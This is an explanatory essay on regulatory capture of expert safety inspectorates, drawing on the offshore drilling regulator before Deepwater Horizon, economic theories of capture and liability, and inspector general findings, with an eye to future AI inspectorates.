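# Regulatory capture of expert safety regulators: Deepwater Horizon, nuclear oversight and lawsuits as a check on AI inspectors

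## Why expert regulators depend on the industries they inspect

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation, by intent or by habit, toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. A much-disputed American example is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and inspected their safety. On April 20, 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rig drilling it, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded and sank. Eleven crew members died. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by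 BP, which was in charge of the well, Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished MMS within two months of the accident. Many observers considered MMS a captured agency, but Carrigan (2014) notes in *Captured by Disaster* that they put more effort into explaining the capture than into checking how far it went or how much it had to do with the spill.

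### What a specialist inspectorate does, and where its staff come from

MMS was a specialist inspectorate, a public body whose technically trained staff examine one hazardous industry and can require changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this job for civil nuclear power in the United States. An AI inspectorate would do it for the companies that develop advanced AI models. The American and British government bodies that test those models today have no power to order changes.

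A company that wanted to drill a well, or change its plans for one, first applied to MMS for a permit, and an engineer in a district office reviewed the application. Inspectors then flew by helicopter to rigs and platforms, where they could cite operators for more than 800 kinds of violation. For a minor violation, such as badly kept records, the operator received a warning and had 14 days to report a correction. If a faulty piece of equipment put people in immediate danger, the inspector ordered the company to shut it off. If the company could not do that without affecting the safety of the whole facility, the inspector shut down the facility until MMS staff authorized a restart. For more serious violations, the agency could also seek a fine, capped in 2010 at $35,000 per violation per day. The Department of the Interior pointed out that a shutdown was often the heavier penalty, because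 many operators were spending between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility.

Most of these steps call for a judgment that a layperson cannot make. Deciding whether a change to a well is safe, or whether a valve that failed its test is dangerous, takes knowledge that people mostly gain by working in the industry. A government can train its own inspectors, as the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, did with more than a year of classes and field work followed by an exam. MMS had no formal training, testing or certification for its inspectors, so it tended to look for recruits who had already worked in oil and gas. On the Gulf coast, where the industry is a large part of ordinary life, those recruits were also likely to have relatives in the business.

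One MMS employee told the National Commission's staff that the agency had trouble attracting the most talented people because industry salaries were substantially higher, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. Another thought that industry had ten times MMS's expertise in containing a deepwater spill. Two more remembered senior officials asking what they would do if the government took over containment from BP. Both said they would hire one of the major oil companies. That answer wasn't corrupt and may well have been right, but a regulator in that position has little basis for challenging what the industry tells it.

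Not every regulator draws on the industry in this way. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which scholars often cite as an agency that its industries have not captured. People who apply to work there probably already hold strong views about protecting the environment. The contrast suggests that the supply of recruits matters as much as the rules they work under, and that regulators may struggle to find independent recruits in fields where few people acquire the necessary skill outside the firms.

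### Capture and its forms

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a narrower definition of capture, which leaves out habit. For them regulation must move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have brought this about on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

- state what the public interest was, in terms specific enough for someone else to prove the statement wrong;
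- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. Their standard suits a scholar assigning responsibility. Someone designing an inspectorate has reason to worry about habit too, because an inspector who sees every problem as the operator does will enforce weakly whether or not anyone planned it. However, claims of capture are harder to refute under a wider definition that includes habit.

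Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace the agency and its policy altogether. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. Earlier scholars worried mostly about firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. With a safety regulator, the usual fear is that firms will obtain rules or enforcement looser than lawmakers intended, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

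In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

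The simplest form of capture is material reward, where officials favor the industry because they get something in return. Carrigan describes bribery and excessive gift exchange in MMS employees' dealings with industry. Theorists had long predicted this kind of conduct, but the public rarely sees it confirmed.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice president at Comcast, which the commission regulates, a little over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss use the case to show that a plausible claim of capture can fall far short of proof. The prospect of a job gives an official a motive to be lenient, but the same official might have voted the same way without it. The effect of hiring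 from industry is even harder to judge, because a former driller may go easy on old colleagues or may know exactly where they cut corners.

Information capture is a regulator's dependence on the firms it regulates for the facts and methods needed to judge them, and it can happen without any reward. Some MMS inspectors told the Department of the Interior that they relied on company representatives to explain the technology at the facility they had come to inspect. The representatives may be honest, but the inspectors have no way to tell. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses the term more narrowly, to mean overwhelming a regulator with technical detail. Interested parties can do this because American agencies must consider everything they submit, and neither Congress nor the courts require much filtering.

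Cultural capture occurs when regulators adopt the industry's outlook through shared background, status and daily contact. According to Kwak, this happens because regulators trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher standing, and listen to people they know socially. He gives an example from 2010, when staff of the new federal consumer protection bureau for finance visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the institution's existing bank regulator, mistaking that person for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

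Laboratory evidence makes the mechanism believable. In one experiment that Kwak cites, researchers labeled some participants "stars," supposedly for their performance on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that it is hard to establish whether such effects decide real regulatory questions, because any regulatory decision has more than enough other causes to explain it.

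These forms overlap in practice but call for different remedies. For example, a ban on gifts does not help an inspector who needs the operator to explain the equipment.

### Staff shortages, promotional mandates and political orders

Weak enforcement has other causes that are easy to mistake for capture, such as a lack of staff. In 2010 MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and even an independent inspectorate of that size would have missed a great deal. But an industry can help to keep its regulator small. A chapter of the National Commission's full report (2011) traced the shortfalls at MMS to a long history in which industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted, or failed to support, stronger oversight and the money to pay for it. If firms lobbied to keep the budget down, they were partly responsible for the shortage, though they influenced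 Congress rather than the inspectors.

A legal duty to promote the industry can produce the same leniency. The National Commission noted that the 1978 law on offshore drilling called for "expeditious and orderly development" of the resource while also requiring the protection of people and the environment. MMS also collected the lease revenue. An official who hurried a permit along was doing part of what Congress had asked. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Under that definition, promoting an industry as a statute requires is not capture. But the definition fails where the industry got the statute it wanted, and Carpenter and Moss allow for this possibility by extending their definition of capture to legislatures.

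Political control, the direction of a regulator by elected officials and their appointees, can work for or against the industry. MMS once proposed that companies report more data on offshore incidents, but the White House Office of Management and Budget agreed with the industry's complaints about cost, and the proposal failed. This is evidence against the view that MMS was completely captured, since the agency had proposed a rule the industry opposed. In July 2010, by contrast, Salazar suspended deepwater drilling, which idled rigs that had no part in the accident.

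### Who outside litigators are

Outside litigators enforce the law through the courts and are not part of the inspectorate. They include attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states and the federal government; private plaintiffs, such as injured workers or fishermen who have lost a season's income; whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing from inside a firm and can sue over it under some statutes; and the law firms these parties hire.

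Their great advantage is the power to compel. An attorney general can often issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, before filing suit. Once a suit is properly under way, it reaches discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give sworn testimony. At the end, a court can award damages or grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The National Commission, a presidential inquiry, had no subpoena power, so it had to request documents that a deckhand whose lawsuit survived the early motions could demand. The commission acknowledged that lacking this power had no doubt complicated its chief counsel's investigation, and he relied in part on persuasion.

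Outside litigators usually lack technical staff. They hire expert witnesses case by case, and in a narrow field many of those experts will have worked for the industry. They do not review plans in advance, and most of their cases begin after someone has been harmed. A law firm paid a share of the winnings looks for large losses it can prove, which may not come from the largest dangers, and an attorney general who faces election may prefer a case that voters can understand. But unlike inspectors, neither needs the company's engineers to complete the next inspection.

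Kwak discusses an encouraging case and a discouraging one from finance. Eliot Spitzer, as attorney general of New York, became prominent for investigating scandals in the financial industry. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey thought the specialist regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been too comfortable with existing market practices to see any urgent need for change.

The discouraging case began in 1992, when a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While her suit was pending, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That put Citibank under the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business, and out of reach of California's. Twenty-five states supported Smiley in the Supreme Court. She lost, because the Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak is careful not to call this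 proven capture, since the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. Even so, the case shows how an inspectorate that sides with a firm can defeat the outsiders by changing the rule they are suing under. (The Court abandoned that form of deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the maneuver would be harder today.)

### The question, and what could answer it

Lawsuits would add a second enforcer, with less expertise and different incentives, to an expert inspectorate that may be captured. They might improve oversight by bringing out facts that inspectors missed or let pass, and by frightening firms into taking more care. But they might also make firms guarded with their inspectors, or push safety spending toward whatever looks best in court.

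The evidence on regulatory capture is uneven. In *Conclusion*, which closes their book, Moss and Carpenter quote Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that empirical research on capture "has not been systematic," and they call this weakness a long-standing open secret in the field. Formal models can show under what assumptions a second enforcer helps, but not how often those assumptions hold. Official inquiries give the fullest picture of how a single agency worked because they draw on interviews and internal files. However, they usually start from a disaster, and Kwak warns that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy. The NRC is a useful case because critics attack it from opposite sides, so each charge can be weighed against the other.

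By comparing many inspectors or decisions, statistical studies can detect whether inspectors with industry ties are more lenient on average. They have trouble showing that the ties are the cause, because careers are not assigned at random. Studies that infer capture from who gained by a rule are weaker still. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any rule benefits somebody, so a study that looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Court records contain sworn testimony and internal documents that inspectors may never have seen, but they cover only disputes that someone thought worth suing over, and they cannot show what a firm would have done if nobody had sued. The record of inspection and litigation for AI developers is still short, so much of the argument has to rely on analogies with oil, nuclear power and finance.

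## What theory predicts about capture and a second enforcer

### Why small groups with large stakes win

The economic theory of capture began with rules about prices and competition. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it mostly benefits them. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year. He was sure that informed voters would have rejected it in a direct vote, so he had to explain how it survived.

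He explains this by the effort it takes to follow an issue. A refiner with millions of dollars at stake in the quota has good reason to follow it, hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians, but a motorist who loses a few dollars a year does not. Voters cannot hold a referendum on every policy, so they elect representatives who decide hundreds of issues at once. A representative who refuses ten large industries their favors gives all ten a reason to back an opponent, while the people who gain from the refusal barely notice it.

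Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the railroads' average haul was long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the highways were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also tested the idea on when states began to license occupations, but called those results "not robust."

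This reasoning carries over fairly easily to safety inspectors, although none of it is about them. An oil company knows what each day of delay costs it. The people a blowout might harm do not know in advance whether it will harm them, and each faces only a small risk, so they have little reason to lobby the inspectorate. The argument fits less well just after a disaster, when the losses are large, visible and concentrated on people who can organize.

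Sam Peltzman generalized Stigler's model in 1976. In his version, a politician wants support from both consumers and firms, so he gives the industry less than it asks for, stopping when another favor would lose as much support among consumers as it gained from firms. This suggests that a safety regulator will usually show what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later position as less absolute than Stigler's. It also gives examples of rules that may improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective, for instance, is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. A dominant firm may therefore welcome a demanding safety rule, so an industry's support for regulation is poor evidence of its motives.

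Economists have doubted Stigler's version of capture theory from early on. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' account of capture the most promising available, but he criticized both the theory and the evidence for it. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Stigler's practical advice has held up better. He thought it useless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads. To change the commission, he argued, people would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than serving the railroads. Outside litigators appeal as a second enforcer largely because their rewards already come from something other than serving the regulated industry.

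### Paying an agency to keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) looks more closely at what an agency can offer a firm. In its model, Congress pays a firm to provide a service without knowing the firm's costs. Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference. Congress sets up an agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof that costs are low, which it can either show Congress or hide by claiming to have found nothing. Congress cannot tell a suppressed finding from an unsuccessful search, so the firm will offer the agency money, favors or future jobs to stay silent, worth up to the amount it would lose if the proof came out.

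Congress can respond by paying the agency more for disclosure than the firm would pay for silence, or by making the finding matter less to the firm. Laffont and Tirole emphasize the second response. A contract that lets a firm keep most of what it saves gives it a strong reason to cut costs, but also leaves it with large profits to protect. A Congress that fears capture therefore tends to let the firm keep less of its savings, which weakens the firm's reason to cut costs.

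Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that regulation simply goes to the highest bidder. In their model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant than when it benefits from keeping Congress informed, because the agency can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it.

A safety inspector is in a similar position. If he finds a faulty valve and doesn't report it, his superiors see the same file they would have seen had the valve been sound. Suppose his report would force the company to make a repair costing $10 million. His silence is then worth up to $10 million to the company. If an outsider has a one-in-five chance of independently discovering the fault and forcing the repair, his silence is worth up to $8 million, and less if the court adds a penalty. This goes beyond Laffont and Tirole's results but follows from their reasoning. A second source of information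 can therefore weaken a corrupt bargain even when nobody sues.

The model covers only an agency that hides what it knows. Under information capture, an inspector may never find a faulty valve, and a reward for disclosure would not help him find it.

### Two predictions about the revolving door

A future job is the most obvious legal way to reward an inspector. The first hypothesis about the revolving door is that inspectors go easy on firms that might hire them. Nobody has to propose a deal if an inspector can see that the companies pay better and remember who caused trouble. If the hypothesis is right, inspectors should be most lenient toward firms that hire former inspectors, and should become more lenient as they get closer to leaving.

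The rival hypothesis is that the prospect of an industry job makes inspectors tougher. Firms hire former inspectors partly for what they know, and a company that wants to pass inspections has more use for someone who found problems others missed than for someone known for leniency. Ambitious inspectors would then study harder and write more and better citations. The chance of a good private salary later might also attract able people to poorly paid public jobs, which would have helped an agency with MMS's recruiting problems.

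Both hypotheses could be true of the same inspector, who builds a reputation for toughness in the early years and then softens toward one likely employer. A statistical test that compares only average severity could miss this. Toughness that raises an inspector's market value also may not improve safety much. Employers have to be able to see it, so inspectors may focus on violations that are easy to document. Inspectors who are valued for understanding complicated rules also benefit if the rules stay complicated.

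### Giving outsiders a seat and the right to sue

The revolving door is one case of a wider dilemma that Ayres and Braithwaite described in *Tripartism* (1991). When an inspector and a firm meet often, share a background and have room for discretion, they can learn to trust each other and solve problems sensibly, but they can also learn to collude. Rotating inspectors and tightening the rules make collusion harder, but they also get in the way of useful cooperation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite cite a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies were more inclined to cooperate than to prosecute when they regulated a single industry and drew many of their inspectors from it. They acknowledge that either useful cooperation or collusion could explain this result.

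To separate the two, they borrow a game from the political scientist John Scholz, in which an agency regulates a firm that emits sulfur. If the agency overlooks technicalities and the firm makes a genuine effort, the firm removes 100 tons and spends $2 million. If the agency insists on every rule and the firm does only what the rules require, the firm removes 75 tons and spends $3 million, so both sides are worse off. If the firm cheats a trusting agency, it removes 50 tons and spends only $1 million. If the agency accepts the firm's voluntary effort and then also demands the full legal requirements, the firm removes 125 tons and spends $4 million. In a single encounter, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If they expect to meet often enough, they can sustain cooperation by each retaliating when the other stops cooperating and cooperating again when the other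 does.

Ayres and Braithwaite then represent capture as a weight, α, that the agency puts on the firm's interests:

agency's payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public payoff)

Here α is the weight the agency gives the firm's profits, from 0 to 1, and the rest goes to clean air. The agency stops punishing a cheating firm once α passes a threshold. If $1 million of the firm's money counts for as much as 25 tons of sulfur, the threshold is one third on Scholz's figures. At that threshold, the agency still gives clean air twice as much weight as the firm's profits.

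Giving weight to the firm's costs also has a benefit, because the agency will not make needless demands of a firm that is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. With Scholz's figures, though, efficient capture also begins at a weight of one third, and a firm that knows it can cheat without being punished will cheat rather than cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that training and professional disapproval can teach inspectors to be reasonable with cooperative firms while still punishing cheats. That would be hard for an inspectorate whose professional culture comes largely from the industry.

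Their main remedy is to add a third party, usually a public interest group. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In a unionized workplace, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If the inspector failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the matter instead. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

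A firm that wants to cheat without being penalized must now win over the third party as well as the agency. If several groups have the right to sue, it must win over all of them, because any one of them can take it to court. Each added group makes capture harder but does not increase what the firm gains from cheating.

Firms can capture the third party too, and Ayres and Braithwaite agree that this happens. They propose competition as the remedy. If members and rival groups can see what deals a group's leaders have made, they can replace the leaders or set up a new group. This works only if the rivals have the money and technical help to understand the deals, which is hard to arrange in a field where most experts work for the regulated firms. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* raises the broader objection that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups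 seriously enough. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called their case "purely theoretical."

A third party may also be too aggressive and sue firms that are cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is most likely when the group lacks information. In their game, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does better by always attacking it. They also expect groups that take part in negotiations to sue only as a last resort, while their right to sue ensures that the other parties listen to them. Most outside litigators can sue but have no part in the negotiations, and they lack the regulator's information until discovery begins.

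### An invented example with two enforcers

How much a litigator adds depends heavily on where the litigator gets information. Suppose an inspectorate detects 60% of violations and acts on 90% of those, so that it acts on 54% of all violations. If capture makes it lenient and it acts on only 30% of the violations it detects, that share falls to 18%.

Add a litigator who catches 20% of violations, whether or not the inspectorate has acted on them. A violation escapes only if both enforcers miss it, so the combined totals are:

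- healthy inspectorate: 1 − (0.46 × 0.80) = 63.2%
- captured inspectorate: 1 − (0.82 × 0.80) = 34.4%

The litigator raises the share of violations caught by about 9 percentage points when the inspectorate is healthy and 16 when it is captured. The second gain is substantial, but it leaves the captured system far below the 54% that a healthy inspectorate catches alone. The litigator would have to catch about 44% of violations to close that gap.

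These gains disappear if the litigator learns only of violations on which the inspectorate acts. A law firm that waits for an official citation before suing may make the violation more expensive, but it uncovers no new violations, so the captured total stays at 18%.

Access to the inspectorate's files, as Ayres and Braithwaite propose, would help a great deal in this example. The captured inspectors still detect 60% of violations but fail to act on most of them, so a litigator who could read their records might raise the total to 60%. But suppose capture works through information instead. The inspectors believe what the company tells them, detect only 20% of violations, and act in good faith on 90% of those. The total is again 18%, but the files now contain only 20% of violations, so reading them adds at most two percentage points.

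| Invented case | Inspectorate alone | With a litigator |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy inspectorate, litigator with own sources | 54% | 63.2% |
| Captured inspectorate, litigator with own sources | 18% | 34.4% |
| Captured inspectorate, litigator who follows official action | 18% | 18% |
| Inspectors detect 60% but rarely act, litigator with their files | 18% | up to 60% |
| Inspectors detect only 20%, litigator with their files | 18% | up to 20% |

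Independent information therefore matters more than an extra enforcer. It can come from employees who report what they have seen, from injured people, or from company documents that the inspectors never requested. But the law can make a litigator depend on the regulator. A full compliance defense shields a firm from liability if it met the regulator's requirements, so a captured regulator's approval would also defeat the lawsuit.

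Litigation could also make the inspectors' work harder. If fear of lawsuits makes firms more guarded, and a healthy inspectorate's detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, the inspectorate acts on only 36% of violations. Together with the litigator, the total is 48.8%, less than the 54% the inspectorate achieved alone. Adding the litigator lowers the total whenever the detection rate falls below about 47%. This can't happen with the captured inspectorate, because the litigator's 20% already exceeds the inspectors' 18%. The case for outside lawsuits therefore depends a good deal on how captured one thinks the inspectorate is.

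The example treats all violations as equally serious and takes no account of how late litigators usually arrive.

### When liability works and when it fails

A lawsuit that comes after the harm can still prevent harm, if firms expect it and take more care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this threat with direct regulation and identified four considerations:

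- **Knowledge.** If firms understand their risks better than the government does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves each firm to choose its own precautions.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause has too little to fear from a lawsuit.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not know what hurt them, or may be unable to prove it.
- **Administrative cost.** Regulators have to inspect firms that never cause an accident, whereas courts mostly deal with those that do.

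By these standards, liability works well for ordinary accidents, where the harm is limited and the victim knows who caused it. Shavell (1983) concluded in the working paper that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), adds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator who knows little about individual firms will set some requirements too low, and the threat of liability can push the more dangerous firms to do more than is required. That model assumes the regulator is poorly informed. If the regulator may also be captured, the case for liability is stronger, but firms are no better able to pay damages.

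A firm's incentive under liability can be written in one line. If it spends x on care, causes harm h with probability p(x), faces a suit with probability q and has assets A, it will try to minimize

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and A)

The public would want the firm to minimize x + p(x) × h, where x is the firm's spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would cause. The firm's own expected costs differ from this sum whenever the firm might escape a lawsuit or the harm exceeds its assets.

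In another invented case, a firm has $2 billion in assets and its operations could cause a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. A safety measure that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point prevents $100 million of expected harm. The firm can lose only its $2 billion, so the measure is worth $20 million to the firm. If the measure costs $50 million, the firm will not buy it, though the public would be better off if it did. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is also only 50%, the measure is worth just $10 million to the firm.

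Courts could correct for the chance that a firm escapes liability by doubling the damages when a suit succeeds, but that does nothing when the firm cannot pay even the original sum. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk and would cover all of it. An injunction does not depend on the firm's assets, but the litigator has to prove the danger before the disaster, which takes technical knowledge that outsiders usually lack. Liability is therefore weakest against very large harms, where a captured safety regulator is most worrying.

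### What litigators gain from suing

A law firm that takes a third of the winnings will turn down a $9 million claim that would cost it $4 million to prepare, however reckless the defendant was. It may also bring a profitable case that does little for safety. Shavell counts the litigants' time and the running of the courts, as well as legal fees, among the costs of liability, and a plaintiff's lawyer bears only part of these. But paying lawyers a share of the winnings partly solves Stigler's problem, since a lawyer can gather thousands of small losses into one claim worth pursuing. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that leaders of unions and campaign groups can win more support by a dramatic confrontation than by a quiet agreement, and that some of them hope for a political career. Elected attorneys general have much the same motives, and their desire for publicity at least gives them a reason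 to disclose what a case turns up. A private plaintiff may have a reason to conceal it, because the company can offer a larger settlement in return for keeping its documents secret, much as Laffont and Tirole expected it to buy the agency's silence.

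## What official investigations found at the offshore drilling regulator

Two investigations by the Interior Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that oil companies gave gifts to MMS employees. Only the later investigation concerned safety inspectors, though accounts of the agency often treat the two as one scandal.

### Gifts to royalty staff and to inspectors

Earl Devaney, then the inspector general, issued three reports in September 2008 on misconduct among staff who handled oil and gas royalties. Much of it took place at an office near Denver, which accepted some of the government's royalties as oil and gas instead of cash and then sold the oil and gas. Devaney's investigators interviewed 233 people and reviewed about 470,000 pages of documents and e-mail. They found that between 2002 and 2006 nearly a third of the office's staff socialized with and accepted gifts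 from companies that did business with the office. Two of the employees who marketed the oil took gifts at least 135 times.

That is strong evidence of material reward, but the Denver staff did not inspect rigs, review drilling permits or write safety rules. The U.S. Department of the Interior had also moved to end the program before the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

The investigation of safety inspectors began with an anonymous letter in October 2008 and centered on the MMS district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The inspector general's office published its findings in May 2010, a month after the blowout. Employees had accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and tickets to sports events from oil and gas companies. Investigators concluded that the practice had been common throughout the office but declined sharply after January 2007, when MMS dismissed a supervisor in New Orleans for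 accepting a gift. In 2008 one inspector made four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there, which he later accepted.

An informant also alleged that some inspectors let company employees fill in the official inspection forms in pencil and then wrote over the entries in ink. If true, this would matter more for safety than the fishing trips, because the companies would have been inspecting themselves. Investigators examined 556 files and found a few forms with both pencil and ink, but they could not tell whether anyone had falsified the results.

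Figures in the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) allow a rough check on whether Lake Charles was unusually lenient. In 2009, 15% of its inspections led to at least one citation. This was the lowest share among the five Gulf districts, but only slightly below three of the others, which were at 17% or 18%. Lake Jackson, in Texas, was much higher at 38%. The gifts had largely stopped by 2009, so these figures can't show how the inspectors behaved while they were accepting them.

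### Two reports from the same interviews

Ten days after the blowout, Salazar set up a Safety Oversight Board of three senior Interior officials. The inspector general's office led the fieldwork, which covered fiscal years 2006 to 2010. In nine weeks its joint team interviewed more than 140 agency employees, surveyed nearly 400 and reviewed more than 2,000 documents. The board reported on September 1, 2010, and the inspector general's office published a fuller version, *A New Horizon*, in December. Of the 64 recommendations in *A New Horizon*, 55 also appear in the board's report. This overlap is little additional evidence for the recommendations, because both groups used the same interviews and surveys.

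The board was also fairly close to the agency. The assistant secretary for land and minerals chaired it, and it consulted two former senior MMS officials and showed a draft to the agency's director. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, sat on the board, but her office wrote *A New Horizon* as its independent view.

Both groups called the employees dedicated but thought there were too few of them. A consultant had told MMS in 2007 that offshore leasing had grown by 200% and oil production by 185% since 1982, while staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983. The offshore program employed about 900 people, according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021), but only 61 were inspectors: 55 in the Gulf, five in the Pacific and one in Alaska. Other accounts put the Gulf figure at about 60, perhaps because they confused it with the national total.

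The share of Gulf drilling rigs working in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 19% in 2000 to 37% in 2009. But the total number of rigs fell from about 200 to about 100 over roughly the same period, which implies that the number in deep water barely changed, at a little under 40. Those deepwater rigs became more complicated to inspect, and inspectors also had to visit about 3,100 production facilities, half of which had been operating for at least 20 years.

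The Pacific region offers a useful comparison, because it belonged to the same agency and enforced the same law. These figures come from the Office of Inspector General:

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Facilities, excluding drilling rigs | about 3,100 | 23 |
| Production inspections, 2009 | about 3,300 | 187 |
| Unannounced share of inspections, fiscal 2009 | under 3% | 92% |
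| Share of inspections by one inspector alone, 2009 | 41% | 86% |

A Pacific facility received about eight production inspections in 2009, and a Gulf facility about one. This gap need not reflect the industry's hold on the Gulf coast, because an inspector with five facilities can visit them often whether or not he sympathizes with the industry. Pacific inspectors worked alone far more often than Gulf inspectors, which their colleagues considered a weakness. Most of the inspectors interviewed said that working in pairs would make it harder for an operator to talk them out of a citation.

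The lack of surprise visits in the Gulf had several causes. Coast Guard security rules required MMS to give some facilities 24 hours' notice. At others, a 2007 directive called for warnings 20 minutes and five minutes before arrival, and helicopter pilots had to call before landing. Several employees had watched operators fix problems as the helicopter came in. Inspectors also reported that some operators stopped work until the inspectors left. The inspector general found that 94% of the inspectors who answered the survey wanted more unannounced visits, while the board put the figure at 90%. All of this could have happened without capture, but investigators also found documents pointing to special notification arrangements with certain companies, which security rules don't obviously explain.

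MMS had also started to inspect less often. Federal law required an inspection of every facility once a year, but in 2008 two Gulf districts began visiting facilities they considered low-risk only every other year. They judged the risk mainly by how little oil or gas a facility produced. Operators were supposed to inspect themselves in the years between, but MMS never required them to send in the results. The agency argued that this freed inspectors to return to dangerous facilities and poor performers. Gulf employees repeatedly told investigators that the agency needed more inspections.

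The information problem began with training, which only 39% of inspectors thought was enough to do the job effectively. New inspectors learned from experienced colleagues and might start working alone after two months or two and a half years, depending on the office. The industry provided some of the available classes, and inspectors worried that these taught them how operators "want it, instead of how it should be." One inspector who went through the Bureau of Land Management's certification program in 2008 said he had learned more that year than in nine years at MMS.

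Employees blamed industry salaries for the shortage of qualified applicants, but neither the board nor the inspector general's office gave a figure for the pay gap. Managers, however, excluded inspectors from a program that helped federal employees repay student loans, saying the job was not hard to fill. Inspectors who did not become leads or supervisors could rise no higher than grade 11 on the main federal pay scale, which has 15 grades.

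### What employees said about pressure

In June and July 2010 the Office of Inspector General sent an online survey to 199 employees with inspection and enforcement duties. Of these, 126 (63%) completed it, and nearly three quarters of the respondents were inspectors, petroleum engineers or their supervisors. More than 60% agreed that the inspection program was operating effectively. But 42% of the inspectors said headquarters gave too little direction and support, and about a third said the same of regional and district managers.

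Inspectors said in interviews that some of the pressure on them was personal. Workers on a platform would tell them that a citation had just cost them a bonus, or that they had a sick wife and would lose their job. One new inspector issued several citations on his first day on a platform, and the company called to complain of his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. The Safety Oversight Board reported that most of the inspectors interviewed said industry often pressed them to minimize violations, while the inspector general's office attributed the same complaint to "some inspectors."

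Operators could also ask a district manager to withdraw a citation, and several inspectors thought managers gave the company the benefit of the doubt. Inspectors who wrote many citations reported pressure, while those who wrote few did not. Inspectors can learn to be lenient this way even if they receive no gifts and aren't hoping for an industry job.

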